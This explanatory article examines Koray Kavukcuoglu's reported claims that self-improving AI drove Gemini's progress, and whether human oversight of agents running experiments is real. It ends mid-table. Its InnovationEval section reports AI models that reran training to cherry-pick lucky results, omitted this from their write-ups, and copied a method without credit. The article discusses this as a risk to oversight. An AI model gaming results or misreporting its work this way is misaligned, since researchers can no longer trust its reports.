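# Koray Kavukcuoglu on keeping human oversight of self-improving Gemini models (November 2026)

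## What Kavukcuoglu said, and the background to it

Koray Kavukcuoglu heads Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini AI models. On 29 November 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview with him about the laboratory's recent progress, and within two days news sites in several countries had summarised it. Most led with the statement that AI which helps to improve itself had contributed to the latest Gemini models.

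Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, 羅 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese site yam News that Google will not completely withdraw human oversight, so that systems that surpass people do not slip out of control. Google's top priority is staying at the frontier of AI, according to the Chinese business outlet 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026). Its long-term goal remains to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

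### Recursive self-improvement and AI-assisted research

Full recursive self-improvement needs no human work between rounds. A model designs, trains and tests its successor, which then does the same. In AI-assisted research, which is more ordinary, people direct the work and AI does part of it, such as writing code or running experiments. The two differ partly in what the AI's work is used for and partly in who decides what to try next.

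Google's own use of Argon, the first of its Gemini 4 models, shows how AI-assisted engineering can become recursive self-improvement. The Chrome team used Argon to untangle part of the browser's code and finished months of work in weeks, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). That work was not recursive, because improving Chrome's code does not improve Gemini. But the same announcement included a case where AI improved the software that AI runs on, a 2.85-fold speedup in running Gemma 4 E2B, another of Google's AI models. If a gain like that helped build the next Gemini, and that model then found further gains, the process would be recursive even if an engineer chose every target.

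The accounts of the interview describe something close to this middle case. 羅 writes that AI takes on writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results, and that the improved model then joins the next round of development. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, gives a longer list that includes designing model architectures and generating training data, and adds that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the loop runs on its own. So "recursive self-improvement" is a defensible name for what Google DeepMind does if it means AI-assisted research whose results feed into the next model. But the phrase also covers the unattended loop, which is probably what readers will picture when they see it in a headline.

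Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) used the phrase more loosely in January, for models that keep learning after their training has ended, which Google was then exploring. The November interview was about successors, but a model of this kind changes through use and need not build one.

A few other terms recur in discussions of the subject:

- An **agent** is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, described Gemini's move in this direction, from giving answers to getting things done for users.
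- **Compute** is the processing capacity used to train models and run experiments. It is scarce and expensive, so whoever allocates it largely decides which research happens. Agents already control part of the compute that goes into developing the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).
- A **chain of thought** is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. It matters for oversight because people, or other AI systems, can read it.
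- **AGI** means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions vary, and 观点新媒体 notes the lack of an agreed one next to Kavukcuoglu's stated wish to get there first. A race to AGI therefore has no agreed finishing line.
- **Human oversight** is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. The last two words carry much of the difficulty when agents work faster than their supervisors can read.

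### His words and other people's

Very little of what circulated after the interview is in Kavukcuoglu's own words. Faisal quotes him directly only on leadership. Kavukcuoglu told the newspaper that being at the frontier is "priority zero" and said, "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier." His remarks on self-improvement and oversight are available only in paraphrase.

Faisal also writes that the interview never quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement", which is the *Financial Times*'s summary of what he told its reporters, and that it gives no figure for how much the technique helped. These two points rest mainly on Faisal's account, which appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology site, and relies partly on a fact-check by someone it does not name. They are still fairly easy to believe, because they go against the article's own headline and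 because none of 羅, The News International and 观点新媒体 quotes him using the phrase or gives a number.

The outlets had no quotation to work from, and they differ in how strongly they state the causal claim. The News International and Faisal call self-improvement a "major factor", while Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it a "significant factor". 羅 reports only that Gemini's gains were connected with self-improvement, while 观点新媒体 attributes them to it. Each of these is a paraphrase of a newspaper's paraphrase, and two are in Chinese, so it would be a mistake to draw conclusions from the word "major". Together, the accounts support the claim that Kavukcuoglu named self-improvement as a cause of Gemini's progress. 观点新媒体 reports that he also credited Google's long practice of developing its own chips, data centres, models, software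 and products.

The accounts also differ on what Google promised about oversight. The News International reports Kavukcuoglu as saying that Google would "maintain" human oversight, which sounds like a pledge to keep what exists today. In Faisal's version, Google would never *completely* give up oversight of the process, and both Chinese-language reports include the same qualification. A company could keep this weaker promise while handing most decisions to its agents and leaving a person at one or two points. The weaker version is probably closer to what the *Financial Times* printed, since three of the four accounts have it.

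In either version, the accounts report a commitment to oversight but no procedure for it. They do not specify who would oversee the models, which steps would need a person's approval, or what would lead Google to halt an agent or a training run. The motive they give is fear of losing control of AI far more capable than people, which Faisal describes as wariness of a "rogue superintelligence".

The interview does not set out procedures, though one would not expect it to, and Google DeepMind has published some elsewhere. In an April post on AGI and safety, Google DeepMind (2025) described regular tests of its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. The interview does not settle whether those rules cover the situation Kavukcuoglu was talking about, in which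 models help build models.

Later outlets also added material from other sources. The News International and Faisal both place Kavukcuoglu's remarks beside figures on how much of the laboratory's code AI now writes. Those figures come from the Gemini 4 Argon report, a safety document that Google DeepMind published in October, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for evidence he gave in the interview. Social media posts went further than the outlets. Faisal writes that some announced DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI, but nothing in the accounts of the interview supports that claim.

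### The change of leadership in August 2026

Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of Google DeepMind for less than four months when the interview appeared. On 5 August 2026 Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), which contained messages to staff from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it until then. They announced that Hassabis would hand over daily operations and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would also advise his successor and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to help influence what came next.

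His successor, Kavukcuoglu, had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team. Pichai credited him with leading the way on DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen, and WaveNet, which generates speech as raw audio. Before August he was the laboratory's chief technology officer. He was also Google's chief AI architect, and he kept that post. As senior vice president he oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers.

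Kavukcuoglu's title is lower than the one Hassabis held. He reports to Pichai and has no stand-alone title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He promises oversight of self-improving models, and he is also responsible for making those models better, for the consumer app that runs on them, and for satisfying the head of the company that sells them. People disagree about how compatible these duties are.

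Nolan's report also explains some of the urgency. Gemini 3.5 Pro, then the next flagship model, was months behind its June target. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on news of the reshuffle. On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor, so Google has a stake in automating AI research both inside and outside its own laboratory.

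In light of the August messages, "priority zero" looks more like a blunt restatement of Kavukcuoglu's instructions than a new policy. Pichai had told staff that Google must accelerate its work and "stay focused on the AI frontier". Before the *Financial Times* interview, The Information had published an on-stage conversation with Kavukcuoglu in San Francisco, titled *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

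### The Gemini 4 models

The progress Kavukcuoglu was explaining consists mostly of four models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which Google released between 13 October and 18 November 2026.

Kavukcuoglu announced Argon on 30 September, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as a frontier model for coding, office work in companies and defence against cyberattacks. Google at first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders, through its Fairwind Program, and used early testers' feedback to adjust the model's guardrails, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026). Developers, businesses and consumers got it on 13 October. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described that release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

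Carbon, which Google calls its strongest model, followed in late October in much the same way. The US government and a subset of the Fairwind defenders tested it before its general release, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that Google widened access on 10 November to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States.

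Hydrogen is the model for fast everyday tasks. Neon, released on 18 November, sits between Hydrogen and Carbon, and Google aims it at complex coding, analysis and business use. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists its price as $3 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $15 per million output tokens. Carbon's standard rates were due to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December. Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that Neon had set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, though 观点新媒体 notes that Google published no user numbers or market share.

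Four releases in just over five weeks is quick for a laboratory that had been months late with its flagship in August. But it is weaker evidence of faster research than it may appear, because Gemini 4 was already well under way by then. Hassabis named it in his farewell note as one of the new models on which the laboratory was making great progress. Google also chose when to ship each model, so the release dates don't show how long each one took to build or how much of that work AI did.

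The staged releases of Argon and Carbon are also the most concrete example of human control in or around the interview. In both cases, people outside the company tried the model, and Google adjusted the guardrails before the public could use it. But a staged release only controls who may use a finished model. Kavukcuoglu, at least in Faisal's account, promised oversight of the improvement process itself, and that improvement has already happened by the time a model reaches the Fairwind defenders.

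## How Gemini models help build their successors

Kavukcuoglu promised human oversight of the process by which one Gemini model helps build the next. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a full description of that process, but its leaders discussed it several times in 2026. The laboratory has also documented one tool of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in detail and with numbers.

### What Gemini's leaders said in 2026

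In May 2026, just after the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash, four of Gemini's leaders tried to predict what they would announce a year later. The Transcript Desk published an edited version of the conversation in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Kavukcuoglu said that the models already wrote code very well and that he and his colleagues used them in their own research. He expected to rely on them more and more and eventually, "at least at the experimental level", to use them to improve components of Gemini. He predicted that by May 2027 the laboratory would be on that path and probably talking about results. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, expected agents working on self-improvement to generate significant components of the models, "all under the guidance of our researchers".

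The transcript is copyedited, and its speaker labels are inconsistent in places. The same joke about having twins is attributed to Oriol Vinyals in one passage and to Noam Shazeer in another. Who made which prediction is therefore a little uncertain, but the general meaning is clear enough.

Of the four, only Kavukcuoglu is still at Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that Vinyals left with Dean for Discovery Loop, along with two other well-known Google engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. In May, Kavukcuoglu had described Vinyals as "going very deep into agents". Within three months, the laboratory had lost some of the people best placed to give the guidance that Dean had in mind.

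Kavukcuoglu's next substantial statement came on 19 November, ten days before the *Financial Times* interview, when Google DeepMind released a 47-minute conversation between him and the presenter Hannah Fry on its own podcast. The episode's official description, listed on moon.fm (2026), calls recursive self-improvement "the topic on everyone's mind". Kavukcuoglu told Fry that agents now control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini and run experiments with it. He also said full recursive self-improvement was still some way off.

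News accounts agree on those two points but differ on how much the agents decide. Radar Digital describes them only as running experiments. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind: KI-Agenten forschen an Gemini mit*, reports that they also plan the experiments and evaluate the results. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, goes furthest, saying that they decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets. Deciding which experiments to run is much closer to directing research than planning them is, because it means choosing among questions. An agent that plans an experiment may only be choosing the settings for a question that a researcher has asked.

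Relying on Faisal's version would be unwise. Schock's article is itself second-hand. It draws on a summary by the technology site The Decoder, and Schock says nobody at the German site that published the article had gone through the video. But Faisal also concedes that Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks don't specify which experiments the agents may run, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the agents choose them.

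"Control" of compute is also vague. Researchers in a large laboratory share a pool of chips, which each team can typically use up to a quota. An agent with its own quota can start and stop experiments without anyone approving each one, and the main human decision is the size of the quota. If the agent has to submit every job to a researcher first, it still "runs experiments", but the researcher can veto any of them. The word "control" suggests the first arrangement, but none of Schock, Faisal and Radar Digital reports enough detail to be sure.

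Several other things remain undisclosed:

- what share of the compute the agents control
- which experiments they run with it, and whether these are small trials or something closer to full-scale training
- which steps need a person's approval, and how often anyone reviews the agents' work
- whether any experiment that an agent ran has changed a Gemini model that the public can use

Kavukcuoglu's May prediction was about the last of these. He predicted the path correctly about six months ahead. He had also expected to be talking about results by then, but the accounts of his remarks so far contain no measured results.

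On 19 November, Kavukcuoglu called full self-improvement distant, and on 29 November he credited self-improvement with much of Gemini's progress. The two statements are consistent if the podcast remark was only about the unattended loop.

### From a research idea to a release

A new Gemini model begins with someone choosing what to try. Dean said in May that usage statistics from Google's products show where the models fall short, as they have long done for Search. In a 2025 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory until August, said he wanted to push known techniques as far as data and compute allow while also spending a lot of effort on ideas six months or a year away. The promising ones would then go into the main branch of Gemini. People decided how to divide that effort, and nothing Kavukcuoglu reportedly said in November suggests that agents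 now make that decision. AI also helps at this stage. In May, one of the four leaders was building a knowledge base from research he had been too busy to read, to serve as a "brainstorming partner".

AI's part in writing the code is the least controversial, and Google DeepMind's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives figures for it. People still have to decide what the agents may use and how they should work. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Google DeepMind staff described a huge internal library of "skills", reusable sets of instructions that agents load for a particular job, and worried that skills could sprawl out of control in a company of Google's size. This is a mundane form of the oversight problem, because it is hard to say why an agent wrote something if nobody knows which instructions it had loaded.

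The agents' new control over compute matters most in the next stage, running experiments. According to Dean, Gemini researchers run many small-scale experiments, present the results, and combine the ideas that look promising, because research compute is limited. Shazeer said in the same conversation that current tools will soon be too slow for agents, because engineers designed them for people. If a task takes 30 days, he said, 29 and a half of them are currently spent waiting. He was speaking loosely, but taken literally, his numbers mean that an infinitely fast model would finish the task less than 2% sooner. Going faster requires rebuilding everything around the model to run at machine speed. A person who has to approve each step is also slow by that standard, so the approvals will come under the same pressure.

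The reports are less clear about how people and AI divide the work of interpreting results. Schock describes agents evaluating their own experiments, and the Taiwanese account of the *Financial Times* interview lists analysing test results among AI's tasks. Vinyals called evaluation "incredibly hard". A test can leak into the training data, so that a model recalls the answers instead of working them out. Measuring a capability in isolation may be a poor guide to how the model will perform in use, and researchers need measures that users would agree with. Human researchers face these problems too, but when an agent both runs and interprets an experiment, a researcher who reads only the agent's summary will have difficulty noticing that the test was bad.

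One Gemini model shapes another most directly through training data. For an older model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as the data for the first and largest stage of training, followed by vetted examples of instructions. But Gemini's smaller models also learn from larger ones, through a technique called distillation. The large model, or teacher, produces a probability for every possible next token. The small model, or student, learns to match all of those probabilities, whereas ordinary training would show it only the token that came next. If the teacher gives 60% to one word and 30% to another, the student gets more information than it would from the correct word alone.

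Vinyals worked with Dean on an early version of distillation, which used 50 specialised teachers, trained on 300 million images, to produce one student. He said it now takes one excellent teacher and a recipe close to the original. He was surprised that each generation of Flash, the small and fast Gemini model, kept matching or beating the previous generation's larger Pro model. This is AI helping to build AI on a large scale, and hardly anyone finds it alarming, probably in part because the student usually ends up weaker than its own teacher. Distillation spreads a capability to cheaper models, but making the next teacher better requires some other method.

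The large training run is the most expensive step. According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu told Fry that each Gemini generation is a one-off, built by hand without a finished template, and that teams are already working on the successors in parallel. Logan Kilpatrick, the Google DeepMind employee who hosted the May conversation, said that merging capabilities into a single model takes a lot of effort, since adding one often means making up for losses elsewhere. So someone must decide which losses are acceptable. The mechanics of the run are easier to automate. Google DeepMind's online guide to its research describes DiLoCo, a method for training one model across distant data centres with little communication between them. Schock also cites a report by The Information that parts of model training already use agents under human supervision. Google has not made public who approves the start of a run,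 or whether an agent can change one that is under way.

Safety tests before release have relied heavily on people's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains how staff identified ways the model might help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They used public literature, surveys of experts and the judgement of specialists inside the company, and they called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. An agent could run such tests quickly once they exist, but deciding which harms to test for takes longer. Google's staff also decide on the release, and they gave outside testers access to Argon and Carbon beforehand.

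### AlphaEvolve, an example with numbers

AlphaEvolve is a system that uses Gemini to improve computer programs. Google DeepMind introduced it in May 2025 with a white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025). The models inside it at that time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, are now several generations old. It remains an unusually well-documented case of Gemini improving something that Gemini itself depends on. It works like this:

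1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function. This is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers as its score.
2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt out of earlier programs and their scores.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the marked parts. The faster model supplies many ideas and the stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
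4. The evaluation function scores each new program. It can start with easy tests, so that weak candidates drop out cheaply.
5. The better programs go into a database, which supplies the next round of prompts. The database also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

Google used this loop on the software that trains Gemini. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, or large grids of numbers. A low-level program called a kernel does this on the chip, cutting each matrix into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best way to cut depends on the matrix's shape, so engineers write a rule for choosing. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time. They collected matrix shapes from real use, then used half in the search and the other half to check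 that the new rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for.

The kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months it had taken engineers.

Making the kernel 23% faster cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel accounted for a small share of that time. If its share was *f*, running it 1.23 times as fast saved *f* × (1 − 1/1.23) of the total, or about 0.19*f*. A total saving of 1% means *f* was about 5%, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time through savings of 1% each would take about 70 of them.

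One percent of a Gemini training run is still worth a lot of money, and AlphaEvolve made other savings too. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. That capacity would otherwise have sat idle, for example on machines that had run out of memory but still had spare processors. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel by about 32%, this one for the "attention" calculation that relates the parts of a text to each other, and simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

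People stayed in control of all this work. They chose the problems and wrote the scoring code. Chip designers checked the circuit change before accepting it. For the data centre rule, Google preferred AlphaEvolve to a method based on a trained neural network, partly because AlphaEvolve produces ordinary code that engineers can read and debug.

This was recursive self-improvement in the looser sense, because one Gemini model found code that made later ones cheaper to train, and a later one can replace it inside AlphaEvolve. But Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each cycle of this feedback loop took months.

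Two results from 2026 follow a similar pattern. Google announced the Gemma 4 E2B speedup along with Argon, and Faisal mentions agents that reduced the resources needed for some quantum algorithms by a factor of up to 290, with a machine checking every step. Both gains are far larger than 23%, but each concerns a different task, and neither measures how much faster Google can build a Gemini model.

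### Why a research direction is harder to score

All of these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that is hard to dispute. For example, a kernel is better if it returns the right product in less time. Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it only handles problems for which someone can write an automatic evaluator.

Choosing a research direction fails this condition in several ways, most obviously because testing takes so long. Suppose that scoring one kernel takes ten minutes on one machine. A hundred machines can then score a thousand candidates in under two hours. But if the candidate is a new way of training large models, and a fair test needs a three-month run, a thousand tests run one after another would take 250 years. In practice, researchers test such ideas on small models, but some ideas that help a small model do nothing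 for a large one.

An idea can also be tested too early. Kavukcuoglu said in May that Dean had long wanted a more flexible and fluid model than Gemini's present design. The team hadn't built it because experiments kept showing that the current design was the right path. That may well be correct, but a new architecture often starts out behind one that hundreds of people have spent years tuning. A loop that keeps whatever scores best today would drop Dean's idea every time. Pursuing it anyway would be a bet on how good it could become, which no test available now can settle.

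Developers also have to decide what to measure. Kilpatrick warned that a team that improves its models against benchmarks alone ends up optimising for those benchmarks. Kavukcuoglu replied that people have to use a model before its makers can learn what users need. Choosing a direction includes deciding what counts as better, and an evaluation function can't help with that because whoever writes it must already have decided.

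This limit is not permanent. Dean describes much of what Gemini researchers do as already a search guided by scores, in which they run many small experiments and keep what works. Agents with their own compute could do a lot of this, and could do more if small tests became better at predicting large runs. Some people at Google DeepMind seem keen for that to happen. *AI is Already Building AI*, Video Highlight's machine-made summary of a talk with the researcher Mostafa Dehghani, reports that he described human involvement in improving models as a bottleneck to remove. The summary gets his name wrong in places, so it is weak evidence of his exact views, but the aim it attributes to him is hard to reconcile with Dean's picture of agents working under researchers' guidance.

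AlphaEvolve's users wrote the evaluation function, so they decided in advance what counted as success, and Gemini could only search for programs that met their criteria. The agents Schock describes, which plan and evaluate their own experiments, may also choose how success is measured. If they do, a researcher who sees only that the scores improved has lost the most important check that AlphaEvolve's users had.

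## How much of the progress came from self-improvement

Google's own assessment, published the month before Kavukcuoglu's interview, is hard to reconcile with what he reportedly said. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

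"End-to-end" means the whole path from an idea to a finished model. If AI halves the time needed to write code but the team spends the saved weeks waiting for chips, the model takes just as long to finish.

### What Google measured

Second-hand accounts of the report give these figures:

- AI writes over 75% of the code.
- Agents made 11.9% of code submissions in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April.
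- Argon completed about half of its runs on 74 machine learning engineering tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 27%.
- On an index built from 123 models and 92 benchmarks, capability has been rising by about 0.1 points a month. Argon is at about 3.3, where the trend would put a new model near 3.0.

AI writes three quarters of the code but agents make only an eighth of the submissions, probably because engineers still submit most AI-written code under their own names. An engineer asks for a function, reads it, changes a few lines and submits it. Agent-made submissions are presumably those where the agent prepared the whole change.

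Both figures measure only indirectly how much faster the work goes. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and nobody has to spend any time on that share, the whole job takes 1 − *s* times as long as before, so the team works 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is 1.08 times as fast for April's 7.5% and 1.14 times for September's 11.9%. By this estimate, the growth in agents' submissions made the team about 5% faster between April and September. The estimate is generous because it assumes that nobody spends time reviewing what the agents submit.

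Putting 75% into the same formula would greatly overstate the speedup, at fourfold, because researchers do much more than write code. If coding takes 30% of their time and AI makes three quarters of that coding instant, they save 22.5% of their time and work about 1.3 times as fast. Even then, the next model arrives sooner only if researchers' time was the bottleneck, and Gemini's researchers are also short of compute.

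The engineering tasks measure what Argon can do when given a job, whether or not anyone at Google gives it one. Its success rate is double that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is a real gain, though part of the difference may come from Argon's larger size. It would also help to know how the successes were spread across the 74 tasks. If Argon always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest, researchers can learn which jobs to give it, but if it succeeds half the time on every task, they have to check all its work.

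### Argon's three-month lead

The index is the only one of these measures that looks at the result of the research, so it matters most for Kavukcuoglu's claim. Building one is awkward, because no laboratory runs every model on every benchmark, and a score of 40% on a hard test may be more impressive than 60% on an easy one. The standard solution comes from educational testing. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

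score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index this way, and Google's index probably works similarly.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model 0.3 points more capable should score 57%. So if Google uses this scale, Argon's lead over the trend amounts to about seven percentage points on a benchmark of medium difficulty.

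Argon is (3.3 − 3.0) / 0.1 = 3 months ahead of the trend line, so a model on the trend line would reach its level around January 2027. Both scores are approximate, and if each could be off by 0.05, the lead is anywhere from two to four months.

Measurement error could be larger than that. Epoch AI publishes a 90% confidence interval for each model on its own index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on that index since September 2024. The interval for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, or about four months of progress at that rate. If Google's index is no more precise, Argon's true lead could be anywhere from one to five months.

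Suppose the lead is real. It is still only the difference between Argon's score and the score that past models would lead one to expect, and everything unusual about Argon contributes to that difference. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that tested the model in September, supplies two candidates that have nothing to do with self-improvement:

- Argon writes a lot before it answers. It averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on the firm's own index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the same score of 53 with 27,000. Some of Argon's capability may come from spending more compute on each answer.
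- Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, and it scored 23 points higher than the previous one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A laboratory that releases big models rarely will move in jumps, so it can be below the trend for months and then land above it.

A larger training run, better data or a good idea from a person could also have produced the progress. Google can't isolate AI's contribution because it has no model, built by the same people in the same time without AI's help, to compare with Argon.

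Google reportedly did not credit automation with Argon's lead, and its figures on code submissions make that reasonable. If agents had made 11.9% of submissions since April, and this had made all Gemini research 14% faster, five months of work would have produced about three extra weeks of progress. The remaining two months or more of the lead would need another explanation.

However, the trend line can't show that AI contributed nothing. Suppose easy improvements are running out, so that researchers working alone would now add only 0.07 points a month, and AI adds another 0.03. The index would still rise by 0.1 points a month and Google would find no acceleration, even though AI was responsible for 30% of the progress.

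### Can Kavukcuoglu and the October finding both be right?

Kavukcuoglu said on a podcast that full recursive self-improvement was still some way off. That is easy to reconcile with the October finding, because agents can run experiments on their own share of compute without speeding up the whole process. The interview is harder to reconcile with it because, according to The News International, he named self-improvement as a major factor in both growing capabilities and faster releases. There are several ways he and the safety report might both be right.

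He may have been thinking of later models. Google's figures on agents' submissions stop in September, and Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon were all out by the time of the interview. But if those submissions had kept growing at the same pace, their share would have reached only about 14% by the end of November. Kavukcuoglu also told Fry that Google's teams work on several generations at once, so much of the research behind Neon must have happened while Argon was still in development. AI's role would therefore have to have grown suddenly in the autumn, which is possible, but Google has published no evidence that it did.

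Kavukcuoglu's claim is more plausible if "self-improvement" has a looser meaning. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that some observers take AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. If Kavukcuoglu meant everything that AI now does for Gemini's developers, including writing most of the code and producing training signals for smaller models, "major factor" is a fair description. It is also compatible with a straight trend line, because AI can be responsible for much of the progress without making progress faster than before.

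The gains may also have been mostly in release speed. AI could shorten the work of testing, packaging and fixing a model without making the best model any better. If models improve by 0.1 points a month, a laboratory gains 0.1 points per release by releasing monthly and 0.6 by releasing twice a year, but the rate of improvement is the same. Four models in five weeks after a long gap would fit this explanation. It would not account for the whole reported claim, though, because Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with gains in capabilities.

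Kavukcuoglu may instead have overstated how much self-improvement contributed. He gave no figure, according to Faisal, and he was speaking as the head of a laboratory that had lost several famous researchers and was trying to show that it was back at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been publishing numbers on how much of their research AI does. A Google executive who played down self-improvement in November 2026 would have seemed to be admitting that Google was behind.

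In its safety report, Google DeepMind had the opposite incentive, to play down any acceleration, because a finding of dramatic acceleration could have had consequences under its own safety rules. Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory behind both statements, so it would be naive to treat either as neutral.

The looser meaning probably explains most of the conflict, and promotional exaggeration some of it. If so, the interview is weak evidence that AI is making Gemini improve faster, and better evidence that Gemini's developers now depend on AI. That dependence matters for oversight even if progress has not sped up, because people still have to supervise the work that AI does.

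### InnovationEval: can AI make a discovery alone?

Outside evidence can show whether a large effect at Google would be surprising. None of it measures Gemini's development directly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval, in which a model carries out an entire small research project: it thinks of a new training method, writes the code, runs the experiments, interprets them, and keeps going until something works. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

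OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch compared its gain with SDPO's gain over the same baseline. For example, if the existing method scores 50 and SDPO scores 60, a new method that scores 51.5 has achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When Epoch compared methods after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that did not come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

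The models' write-ups would have given a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Training results vary at random, so if a useless method gets ten runs, the best will on average come out about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

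Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results could no longer show whether they would have invented the method. They still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

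This supports Kavukcuoglu's podcast remark much more than it undermines his interview. InnovationEval tests unattended research, which he called distant. It provides little evidence about a researcher who supplies the idea and has agents run 50 variations of it. It also covers only one discovery, and no Gemini model took part in the main comparison. Owen and Bye themselves stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

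The misleading write-ups are more troubling for Google. According to Schock's account of the podcast, agents plan and evaluate their own experiments on Gemini. If those agents behave like Sol and Fable 5, a researcher who relies on their summaries will sometimes add a change to the next model because of a lucky run, and believe that self-improvement is working.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

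OpenAI has published far more than Google about how its researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, reported that its agents had been doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday by the middle of August. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added success rates up to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarised them:

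| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
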